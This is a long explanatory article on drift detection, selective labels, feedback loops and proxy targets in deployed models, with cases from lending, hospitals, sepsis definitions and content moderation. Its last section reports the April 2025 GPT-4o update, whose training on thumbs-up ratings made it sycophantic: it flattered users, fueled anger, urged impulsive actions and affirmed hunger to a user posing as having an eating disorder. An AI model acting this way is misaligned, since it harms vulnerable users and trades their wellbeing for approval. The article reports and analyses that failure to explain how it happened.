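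The researchers had 1,093,587 labeled transactions from 5.6 years. They trained a random forest on the first 400,000 to predict whether each transaction was accepted or refused, then replayed the rest in order. They compared 16 ways of scheduling retraining, including fixed intervals, DDM, ADWIN and detectors that need no labels. In the realistic version, each new model went into use 38 days after the data that triggered its training. They scored predictions with Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also counted how often each method retrained, because approving a model is the most expensive step for the bank.

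The best score was 0.5909 without delay, from a version of the Page-Hinkley test, and 0.5871 with delay, from HDDM-W, the version of HDDM with weighted averages. Simonetto and colleagues say that ignoring delay overestimates by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limit the damage from drift. That figure appears to describe the improvement over never retraining, because the score fell by less than 1%. They estimate that a difference of 0.01 in the score corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the drop is equivalent to about 1,100 transactions.

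Detectors were still useful at this bank. When labels were delayed, HDDM-W retrained 32 times and did better than the best fixed schedule, which retrained 136 times. A fixed schedule worked best for an organization that could retrain at most seven times. DDM and EDDM were not among the best choices at any number of retrainings, with or without the delay.

Results were worse on the New South Wales electricity prices, where detectors had looked good in tests with immediate labels. With the bank's 38-day delay, no method beat keeping the original model throughout. With delays of one day for labels and nine days for deployment, detectors that monitor errors became the best choice for anyone willing to retrain at least 12 times. Halving or doubling the deployment delay also changed the ranking of methods, so a detector tuned for one approval process may be a poor choice after that process changes.

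### Refused applicants

The lender also refuses 1,000 applicants a month. Suppose 30% of them would have defaulted, which is well above the break-even rate, so refusing them makes sense. Then a large employer opens in the region and hires many people of the kind the model refuses. Now only 8% of the refused applicants would default.

| | Default rate, accepted applicants | Default rate if the lender had accepted the refused ones | Default rate on record |
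|---|---|---|---|
| Before the employer arrives | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Afterward | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The refused applicants have become better borrowers than the accepted ones. The lender gives up an average profit of $44 on each refusal, or $44,000 a month, and the applicants go without credit they would have repaid. If their application forms look the same as before, no detector can find the change, because the log contains everyone's inputs but only the accepted applicants' outcomes, and these have the same distribution whether or not the change has happened. The same is true of a label reversal in unlabeled data.

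*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalized the problem of labels that cover only some cases, using bail as the main example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and a model's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on all defendants.

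A change in who gets a label can also look like drift even when people's behavior hasn't changed. If the lender increases the applicants it accepts from 1,000 to 1,250 a month, and 20% of the additional 250 default, the recorded default rate rises from 10% to 12%.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem as "verification bias", according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Only patients whom doctors chose to test have a definitive diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 20 of them have the disease. Doctors test only the 50 with the most worrying symptoms and find 15 cases. The disease rate among tested patients with normal ECGs is then 30%, although the rate among all patients with normal ECGs is 2%. If doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG and a quarter of them have the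 disease, a model trained only on ECGs and test results will learn that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk than an abnormal one.

Retraining on selected cases can make such errors permanent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, restated here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have x = −1 and 10% have x = 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, between 0 and a limit B. It estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and accepts applicants with θx ≥ 0.

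If every applicant's label were known, the best available value would be θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But a model that starts at any higher value accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so a larger θ always fits the recorded data better, and retraining pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives nine applicants in ten a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The example is artificial because the model is too simple to learn that everyone repays. It proves that the gap can be as wide as the model's parameters allow, but not that it usually is.

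### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used "reject inference" to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists several versions, including some that extrapolate from accepted applicants or give more weight to those who resemble refused ones. These methods cost little because they need no new loans, but they assume that inputs relate to repayment in the same way for accepted and refused applicants. They would therefore miss the new employer's effect, because the data on accepted applicants is unchanged and extrapolating from it still gives 30%.

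Weighting also needs some accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, and there are none if the model refuses everyone with less than a year in their job. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to supply some of the missing labels. This is reasonable while the experts are right, but it would hide a change that made their shared judgment out of date.

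Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method. For each refused applicant, the lender states a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, for the probability of repayment, and training uses a pessimistic loss that allows for any value between them. For a standard linear model, they prove that one round of such training gives parameters no further from those with complete labels than

(R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l).

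O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones, R limits the size of the inputs, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves. If the lender refuses half of its applicants and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.5. If it can narrow each probability to a range 0.2 wide, the average is 0.1 and the guarantee is five times as tight. In the lending experiments, the method came close to retraining with every label. However, the guarantee holds only while the ranges are correct. If a lender put the refused applicants' chance of repaying between 60% and 80% and the true chance rose to 92%, the range would be wrong, and the lender could not tell from its log.

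### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will develop kidney injury. In a trial run, doctors don't see its predictions. The model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them develop the injury. Another 20 cases occur among the 800 patients it didn't flag. The model has made 100 false alarms and missed 20 cases, for an error rate of 12%.

The hospital then shows doctors the warnings, and they treat all flagged patients early, which prevents 60% of the injuries in that group. Of the next 200 flagged patients, only 40 develop the injury. The total number of injuries falls from 120 to 60, but the records contain 160 false alarms and 20 missed cases. The error rate rises to 18% because each of the 60 prevented injuries counts as a mistake. DDM would eventually signal drift. The alarm would be correct in the narrow sense that the recorded outcomes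 for a given kind of patient have changed, but the model is as good as before at finding patients who need treatment.

Now suppose that the hospital responds by retraining on the new records, and that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%.

| Model | Predicted risk for the flagged kind of patient | Do doctors treat them? | Injuries per 200 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on untreated patients | 50% | Yes | 40 |
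| Retrained after treatment begins | 20% | No | 100 |
| Retrained again | 50% | Yes | 40 |

The second model accurately describes its training data. It is harmful because doctors read 20% as the risk without treatment, when it is the risk with treatment. Each retraining reverses the effect of the previous one, so the hospital alternates between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

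If doctors respond less abruptly, the predictions may settle down. Suppose they treat a share of these patients equal to the predicted risk, p. The recorded rate of injury is then 50% × (1 − 0.6p), and successive models predict 50%, 35%, 39.5% and 38.2%, ending near 38.5%. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that retraining always converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. The theorem does not guarantee a good result. At 38.5%, predictions match the records and no error-based detector would raise an alarm, but 77 of every 200 patients are injured, compared with 40 if doctors treated them all.

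*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests that accurate models have been hard to put into practice partly because doctors can change a patient's condition between the prediction and the outcome. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating the diagnostic model T-MACS, warns that using the model can itself lower its measured performance. The documented decline it mentions, in the EuroScore model of death after heart surgery, came from changes in the patient population, so it is not evidence for this effect.

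### Adjusting for treatment

If the hospital records who received treatment, it can try to estimate what the injury rate would have been without it. With a recorded rate of 20% and a treatment that prevents 60% of injuries, the untreated risk is 20%/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed effect. If the hospital assumed that treatment prevented only 40% of injuries, its estimate would be 33%.

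The adjustment is least reliable when the untreated risk or the treatment's effect changes. Suppose the recorded rate among treated patients rises from 20% to 30%. Their untreated risk may have risen from 50% to 75%, or the treatment may now prevent only 40% of injuries instead of 60%. Both explanations fit the records, but only a rise in untreated risk is a reason to change the risk model.

Training only on untreated patients avoids the calculation, but those patients probably went untreated because they looked healthier to their doctors. This brings back the problem of selective labels.

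### Requesting labels for chosen cases

If an expert is available to label examples, a system can obtain labels only when it needs them. Yu and colleagues tested two detectors that use labels only after a first alarm from unlabeled data. On seven artificial streams, the detector based on the model's uncertainty used labels for 13% to 35% of examples, whereas DDM needed them all. The uncertainty-based detector also detected changes better than DDM on most of these streams. The other detector, which checks each input separately, used over 96% of the labels on two streams, so labeling on demand does not always greatly reduce the number of labels needed. On an eighth stream, only the correct answers changed. Neither detector used any labels there, and both missed every change, while DDM performed very well.

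Checking a fixed random sample avoids that failure because it does not wait for an alarm, but it requires steady work. If the news site's moderators take two minutes to judge a comment, a sample of 100 takes them more than three hours. The clustering that Pham and colleagues used in CDSeer is one way to reduce this work.

Neither approach helps the lender much. An expert can read a comment again, but the lender can find out whether a refused applicant would repay only by making the loan and waiting a year.

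### Lenient and strict judges

Sometimes differences between decision-makers supply part of the missing information. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the court recorded what those people did next.

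The researchers started with defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and asked whom a stricter judge should detain first. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the lenient judges did and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the model's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points. This comparison only adds detentions to a group whose behavior is known, so it doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, "contraction", also relies on differences between decision-makers.

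The approach is less useful for deciding whom to release. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar defendants who were released, and they acknowledge that judges may have seen something that the records omit. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, identify when differences between decision-makers are enough to calculate a model's error exactly, and give upper and lower limits on the error when they are not.

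A single model with a fixed cutoff removes these differences. Two applicants who submit identical information always get the same decision, and some kinds of applicant never get a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, which found that such cutoffs can lead to poor decisions even when the population does not change.

### Random exceptions

The lender can restore some variation by accepting a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, or 50 a month. While 30% of them default, it loses an average of $110 on each, or $5,500 a month. If it sets an alarm for seven or fewer defaults in a month's group, it gets a false alarm in less than 1% of months. After the new employer arrives and the default rate falls to 8%, each group has a 96% chance of triggering the alarm. The lender could then start accepting the other 950 applicants a month, at an average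 profit of $44 each.

The labels still take a year to arrive, so the lender pays for at least 12 months of exceptions before it learns anything. It also has to choose the applicants at random. If loan officers pick the 50 most promising ones, a low default rate might reflect their judgment, and the lender might learn little about the other 950. Making exceptions for a smaller share of applicants would cost less, but alarms would be slower or less reliable. The lender could also limit exceptions to applicants just below the cutoff, who are less likely to default, but it would then learn nothing about the rest.

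Random exceptions can harm people as well as lose money. A borrower who defaults on a loan that the model would have refused may be worse off for having received it. In the hospital, a random exception means withholding a warning. If the hospital did this for 5% of flagged patients, or ten of every 200, five of those ten would develop kidney injury instead of two. The resulting estimate of the untreated risk would be based on only ten patients, too few to distinguish a risk of 50% from one of 75% with any confidence.

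## When designers want something new and the data do not show it

The lender never learned whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the hospital's own treatment changed the outcomes in its records. The news site has neither problem if moderators again read every comment as soon as it appears. Its log is then complete and up to date, so DDM and ADWIN can work as their designers intended. But the labels in the log are the moderators' decisions, and the policy team may later want different decisions.

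Suppose the team decides to ban comments that promote miracle cures, which the old policy allowed. These comments make up 8% of the total. The moderators have not heard about the decision and keep labeling them "leave". The filter learned from the moderators' past labels, so it also predicts "leave" for every such comment. The moderators' labels match what the team wants on all other comments.

| Kind of comment | Share of all comments | Filter disagrees with moderators (share of all comments) | Filter disagrees with policy team (share of all comments) |
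|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle cures | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Everything else | 92% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 5% | 13% |

The recorded error rate is still 5%, below the fixed limit of 8% that an engineer might have set before launch, but the filter now disagrees with the team on 13% of comments. In the first section's figures, moderators flagged 19% of comments and the filter caught 89% of those. The team now wants 27% flagged, and the filter catches only 63% of those. On a site with 1,000 comments a day, 80 that the team wants removed stay up every day.

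### Why no detector can find the change

The argument that a drift detector cannot help here has two premises:

1. Whether the detector raises an alarm depends only on the inputs, predictions and recorded labels in the log, and perhaps on random numbers that the detector generates.
2. The intended target changes, but the log has the same probability distribution as it would have had without the change.

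The rest follows as it did for the label reversal in unlabeled data, with the whole log in place of the inputs. For any detector A,

P(A raises an alarm | Y\* changes) = P(A raises an alarm | Y\* stays the same).

If nothing else in the stream has changed, the right-hand side is the detector's false-alarm rate, however many comments it processes. A detector that gives a false alarm in 2% of months has a 2% chance of raising an alarm in the month when the policy team changes its mind, and that alarm would be a coincidence.

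The premise about what a detector reads is close to a definition. Gower-Winter and colleagues formally describe a detector as a function that takes a window of examples and returns 0 or 1. The premise about the log is a factual claim that must be checked for each system. It holds on the news site as long as readers write the same kinds of comments and moderators apply the old rule to them. It has to hold for the whole sequence of entries, not just each entry, because detectors compare entries over time.

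Recorded labels would have solved the problem in the label reversal case, but here every label is available immediately and the detector still can't find the change. Dividing the stream by topic doesn't help, because a separate detector for health comments would find no rise in recorded errors on that topic. Retraining the filter every night doesn't help either, since the new filter also depends only on the inputs and recorded labels and would learn the old rule again.

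The same equation determines what a manager should infer from an alarm or its absence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance in any month that the team has changed its mind about something without telling the moderators. Her estimate should stay at 10% with or without an alarm that month, because an alarm is equally likely whether or not the team has changed its mind.

### When the moderators switch overnight

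Three months later, the moderators receive new guidance, and all of them start flagging miracle cures on the same morning. The recorded error rate jumps from 5% to 13%. If errors arrive in exactly the expected numbers and the detectors last restarted 100,000 comments ago, ADWIN with δ = 0.05 raises an alarm after about 180 comments and DDM after about 1,750. Both detect the switch within two days. But by then, about 7,200 comments that the team wanted removed have stayed up, and the alarm dates the change three months too late.

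DDM's alarm gives no clue about which comments are responsible, but an engineer could look through the new errors and find that nearly all the additional ones concern miracle cures. Even that would leave at least three explanations:

- The policy team has changed the rule.
- The rule is the same, but readers have changed. Sellers of illegal drugs, which the site has always banned, now use the wording of miracle-cure comments as a code.
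- Neither has changed. The moderators have misread a leaflet about advertising and are removing comments that the team wants left alone.

In each case, the same texts arrive with new labels, so P(Y|X) changes in the same way. The logs could be identical, and even a detector that used the full text of every comment could not distinguish between the explanations. Retraining on the new labels is the right response to a new rule or to coded drug sales, but if the moderators are making a mistake, retraining would teach it to the filter.

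### A definition revised by experts

Sepsis prediction is a documented case in which the target changed on a known date. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use models to predict it so they can start treatment early. A 1991 consensus conference defined it in terms of inflammation. Under that definition, an infected patient had sepsis if they met at least two of the four SIRS criteria: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90, rapid breathing, and an abnormal white blood cell count.

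In 2016, a task force of 19 specialists replaced this rule in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues). The paper defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. The practical test is a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score that grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A patient can meet either rule without meeting the other.

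| Patient with an infection | 1991 rule | 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 38.5°C, heart rate 100, all organs working normally | Sepsis | Not sepsis |
| No SIRS criteria, but creatinine (a measure of kidney function) has risen from normal to 2.5 mg/dL | Not sepsis | Sepsis |

The task force unanimously considered the old SIRS criteria unhelpful. Many hospital patients meet them without ever developing an infection. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients admitted to intensive care with an infection and new organ failure did not meet them. Among intensive care patients with suspected infection, SOFA predicted death in the hospital better than SIRS, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.64. Outside intensive care, the two were close, at 0.79 and 0.76.

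Publishing a definition does not change any patient's temperature or blood tests. If a hospital had trained a model on labels from the 1991 rule, and its software kept computing labels the same way, the task force's work would not have changed its log. Both premises would hold, and the recorded error rate would look normal while the model missed patients like the one with failing kidneys.

Some labels were bound to lag behind the new definition of sepsis. Singer and colleagues warned that the international diagnostic codes, which many researchers use to identify sepsis patients, might take several years to change. They recommended that hospitals meanwhile record the new "sepsis" under the codes for what used to be called "severe sepsis". According to *Sepsis Definitions* (2017), the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines accepted the task force's new wording and dropped "severe sepsis" as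 a category, but did not adopt qSOFA, the task force's quick bedside screening score. The same article gives a qSOFA score of two or more as the test for sepsis, although Singer and colleagues meant qSOFA as a prompt to investigate further and used the full SOFA score to identify sepsis. If doctors who write about the definition can confuse the two scores, people who label records may do so too.

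Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, makes one of the most widely used prediction models. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own data with Sepsis-3 labels. That was more than six years after the task force published the Sepsis-3 definition.

When a hospital does update its labeling software, a detector should react, because the new labels behave differently. *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock* found that a patient's recorded state switched back and forth much more often under the older criteria, which used SIRS. Each new measurement can change whether a patient meets the SIRS criteria, whereas SOFA uses the worst values from the past 24 hours. The alarm would therefore come when the software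 was updated, not when experts changed their minds.

Recorded diagnoses can also change while the disease and its definition stay the same. Singer and colleagues note that reported sepsis has become more common partly because, in some countries, certain codes bring higher reimbursement. A detector may flag such a change in billing but miss a change in the definition.

The revision would not have affected a model that predicts death in the hospital. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* contrasts the two targets, noting that death rates vary from hospital to hospital but the definition of death usually doesn't. But predicting death isn't the same as finding patients whom early treatment could help, so a hospital that chose this target for its stability would be using a proxy.

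The sepsis case confirms that a target can change while the labels stay the same, but it does not test detectors. The news site's problem is harder in one respect, because hospitals could learn of the new sepsis definition from the leading medical journal where the task force published it. The task force also numbered the definition, like a software release, to emphasize that others would follow, so hospitals knew to expect further changes.

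### A proxy that never matched the aim

The gap between Y and Y\* can also exist from the start. Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They choose patients using commercial algorithms that estimate future health care costs rather than care needs. The *bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this kind of mismatch "label bias", in which a biased proxy replaces the ideal prediction target.

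*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, their doctor received information about them and considered whether they would benefit.

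The researchers asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. Let R be the risk score and H a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The score has no racial bias in this sense if

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where E stands for the average. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so the Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

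The cause was the choice of cost as the label. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated Black patients' needs.

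The algorithm worked when judged by the recorded label. According to the summary of the earlier finding in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An engineer who monitored the size of the errors separately for each group would have seen no problem. The fixed limit that would catch a filter with a constant 30% error rate would not have helped either, because the errors were not in the column that the limit applied to.

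This case fits the argument even though nothing changed. The same inputs, scores and costs could have come from a health system where costs reflected need equally well in both groups, and a detector would treat the two systems identically. A detector would also miss the change in aim if an insurer bought the algorithm to forecast spending and later used it to find the sickest patients, because every cost in the log would still be correct.

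Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing each score with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's electronic records, rather than only with costs. The hospital already had these records, but someone had to decide that they, and not the bills, reflected the program's purpose. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that when the researchers trained a new algorithm on biological data instead of insurance claims, the bias fell by 84%. The number of chronic conditions among Black patients that the algorithm failed to account for fell from nearly 50,000 to fewer than 8,000.

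### Aims that people discover by judging outputs

The policy team and the sepsis task force both knew what they wanted before and after their decisions. Often, though, people find out what they want only when they look at examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". Unlike concept drift, it is a change in the standard a person uses to judge outputs, not in the distribution of the data.

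They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of a language model. EvalGen suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool then writes several automatic checks, as code or as instructions for another language model, and keeps the one that best matches the grades.

Nine professionals with experience of language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a language model had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and not extract hashtags. Participants thought aloud as they worked.

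Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The right grade for some of the model's answers had changed even though the tweets and the answers were the same.

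People can want different things from the same written rule. In one example, all participants wanted no entities with hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the hashtag character. An output that listed "Nike" would pass the check for both, but only one of them wanted that output. A log of tweets, outputs and check results would be the same for the two participants.

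One participant in the study twice graded an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The recorded label therefore reflected the old standard, even though the participant had already adopted a new one.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine volunteers recruited on Twitter, so their results cannot show how common criteria drift is. The volunteers were also setting up an evaluation rather than running a system over months. The researchers doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for an hour or two longer, because participants were adjusting their standards to the outputs they saw, and a new model with different outputs could start the process again. They compare this with teachers who revise a grading guide as they read more students' work, and with courts, where new cases keep raising questions that the law has not settled. These comparisons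 are plausible, but the study did not run long enough to test whether criteria eventually settle.

For a deployed system, criteria drift means that Y\* may not exist for some inputs until somebody looks at them. For example, the policy team may have no view about a comment that recommends a real medicine for the wrong disease. When the team forms one, it sets Y\* for that comment for the first time rather than changing it. The argument about detectors still applies, because the log is the same whether or not the team has formed a view.

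### If the label is the target by definition

An engineer might deny that there is any Y\* apart from Y. On this view, the filter's task is to predict the moderators' decisions, and it still does so with 95% accuracy. The policy team has started to want a different system, which is not a fault in the current filter or its detector. If the engineer is right that the target is whatever the log records, then the premise that the target can change while the log stays the same is false.

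The technical definitions support the engineer. Hinder and colleagues define drift only as a change in the process that generates the data. Readers write the same kinds of comments as last year and moderators treat them the same way, so no concept drift has occurred and a detector should raise no alarm.

The objection also holds in practice for some systems. If the task is to forecast whether the electricity price will be above its recent average, the recorded price determines the correct answer, regardless of anyone's opinion. The same may be true of moderators' judgments on a news site whose owners have decided that those judgments are the policy.

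Elsewhere, people who choose labels often say that they want something other than what the label measures. The stated goal of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was to identify complex health needs, not high bills. The sepsis task force distinguished a definition, which describes the illness, from clinical criteria, which help doctors recognize it. It acknowledged that no current clinical measure captures the "dysregulated" response in its definition, and it called a two-point rise in SOFA a proxy for organ dysfunction.

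The objection also implies that a moderator who misreads a rule has not made a mistake, since it treats the moderators' entries as correct by definition. Few organizations would accept that. The objection does show that the detector has not malfunctioned, but it leaves 80 unwanted comments a day on the site and gives the team no way to find out about them.

### If the team labeled everything itself

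The policy team, instead of the moderators, could label every comment by the team's current standard. Y would then equal Y\*, so any change in the standard would show up in the log at once. In principle, this too would completely remove the premise that the log stays the same. On the day the team decided against miracle cures, the recorded error rate would rise to 13%, and ADWIN would raise an alarm after about 180 comments.

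Labeling every output takes too much work for most systems. At two minutes each, labeling 1,000 comments a day takes more than 33 hours of work daily. Shankar and colleagues reject the same idea for automatic checks on language models, because having the user label every output would align the checks fully but defeat their purpose. Labeling a small random sample, which a later section covers, keeps much of the benefit for far less work.

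Even with unlimited time, the team's labels would not perfectly reflect what it wants. Three participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while grading, and several went back and changed earlier grades. If the team refined its standard during the week, Monday's labels would no longer match it by Friday. A detector might then raise an alarm because the labelers had learned to express what they wanted more precisely, even though they still wanted the same thing.

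A team may also disagree about individual cases. In the sepsis task force, 13 of 18 members voted to require both low blood pressure and high blood lactate in the criteria for septic shock. If the members of such a group took turns labeling records, the label for a disputed patient would depend on who was on duty, and a change in the rota could be mistaken for a change in the target.

### If the new aim leaks into the log

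Another reply is that people act on what they want. An editor who dislikes miracle cures will see one on the site and have it removed, and readers will complain. On this view, Y and Y\* are separate, but a change in Y\* will sooner or later change the log's distribution at least slightly.

If a trace does reach the log, the equality in the argument no longer holds, and a detector may find the change. Its chance of doing so depends on the size of the trace. Suppose the team overrides a share of the moderators' decisions on miracle cures, and each override changes the recorded label to "flag". The table shows how many comments it takes for the expected rise in errors to equal three standard deviations, as in the earlier football club example.

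| Share of miracle-cure comments overridden | Recorded error rate | Comments needed | Time at 1,000 comments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.08% | 670,000 | 22 months |
| 5% | 5.4% | 27,000 | 27 days |
| 25% | 7% | 1,100 | About a day |

The reply is right that the premise seldom holds exactly, but a small leak may be of little practical use. At 1%, the team overrides fewer than one comment a day. The team would probably have told the moderators about the change long before a detector detected it.

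A monitor that counts overrides would do much better than one that tracks the total error rate. If the team normally overrides one decision a month, four in a week would be very unusual. But this monitor needs a system that records who changed a label, and editors have to use that system. If an editor deletes a comment from the page or messages the moderators about it instead, the monitor will miss the override.

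Complaints are less direct evidence because they express what readers want, which may differ from what the team wants. If the team changed the target because readers had complained, the complaints rose before the change. If it acted on a lawyer's advice, readers may not complain at all, or may complain only when their favorite cures start to disappear. Ratings from chatbot users, which the next section covers, may also reflect what users want rather than what designers want.

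People also don't always know that they have something to complain about. A patient whom the cost-based algorithm ranked too low may never have heard of the program. Doctors could have corrected such errors, since the hospital asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile, but the algorithm was already in use across the country when Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' health.

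If the engineers knew that a change in the aim would lead to many overrides, finding no trace of them would be good evidence that the aim had not changed. For example, if a site's team reliably overrides a quarter of the decisions it dislikes, a week with no such overrides would make a change of this size very unlikely. But engineers seldom know what share of disliked decisions the team overrides, and that share is probably lowest when the team has not yet noticed how the filter treats the comments in question.

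The participant in Shankar and colleagues' study who graded for consistency shows that a label can completely hide a new aim, even when the person entering the label holds that aim. The researchers learned of this only because they had asked participants to think aloud.

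## Monitoring language models and agents in use

The comment filter can give only two answers, so a moderator's entry either matches its prediction or does not. Suppose the news site also launches an assistant that answers readers' questions about its articles, using a language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. Two good replies to the same question may not share a single sentence, and nobody has written down the correct one, so the log contains no labels. Agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, raise the same difficulty, because different series of actions can do the job equally well.

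Developers replace the missing labels with ratings from users, scores from an automated grader, or results on a fixed set of test questions.

### Substitutes for labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a user who chose to click liked the answer. An engineer can code a thumbs-down as 1 and a thumbs-up as 0, then run any error-based detector on the ratings. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, users rate 1% of them, and 20% of the ratings are negative. After 10,000 ratings at that level, the negative share jumps to 30%. If ratings arrive in exactly the expected numbers, ADWIN with δ = 0.05 raises an alarm about 270 ratings after the jump, when the assistant has given about 27,000 more answers. Ratings are also selective labels, like the lender's repayment records. If annoyed users close the page instead of clicking, the negative share can fall while the assistant gets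 worse.

An automated grader is usually a second language model that reads each answer together with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and returns a verdict. It can grade every answer within seconds, but its verdicts depend on the grader model's version and the rubric's wording. DDM can use a pass-or-fail verdict but not a score from 1 to 5. ADWIN can use either, but an engineer must first rescale the score to between 0 and 1.

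Before launch, developers run each new version on a test set, which is a fixed collection of prompts with reference answers or automatic checks. Because the prompts stay the same, changes in what users ask don't affect the score. Small declines are also hard to detect. With 500 prompts and a pass rate of 80%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a drop of three points could easily be chance. With about 3,200 prompts, the same drop would equal three standard deviations. Comparing versions prompt by prompt reduces the noise, since different versions tend to fail on many of the same prompts.

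### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

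OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, including those for behavior. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either,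 although its published guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. The company decided to launch based on the test results, despite the testers' impressions.

After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

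The proxy failure occurred in training. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down measures whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, while OpenAI wanted answers that were good for the person. The two usually agree, since a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. But rewarding a model for thumbs-ups also favors answers that please people by agreeing with a bad idea. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

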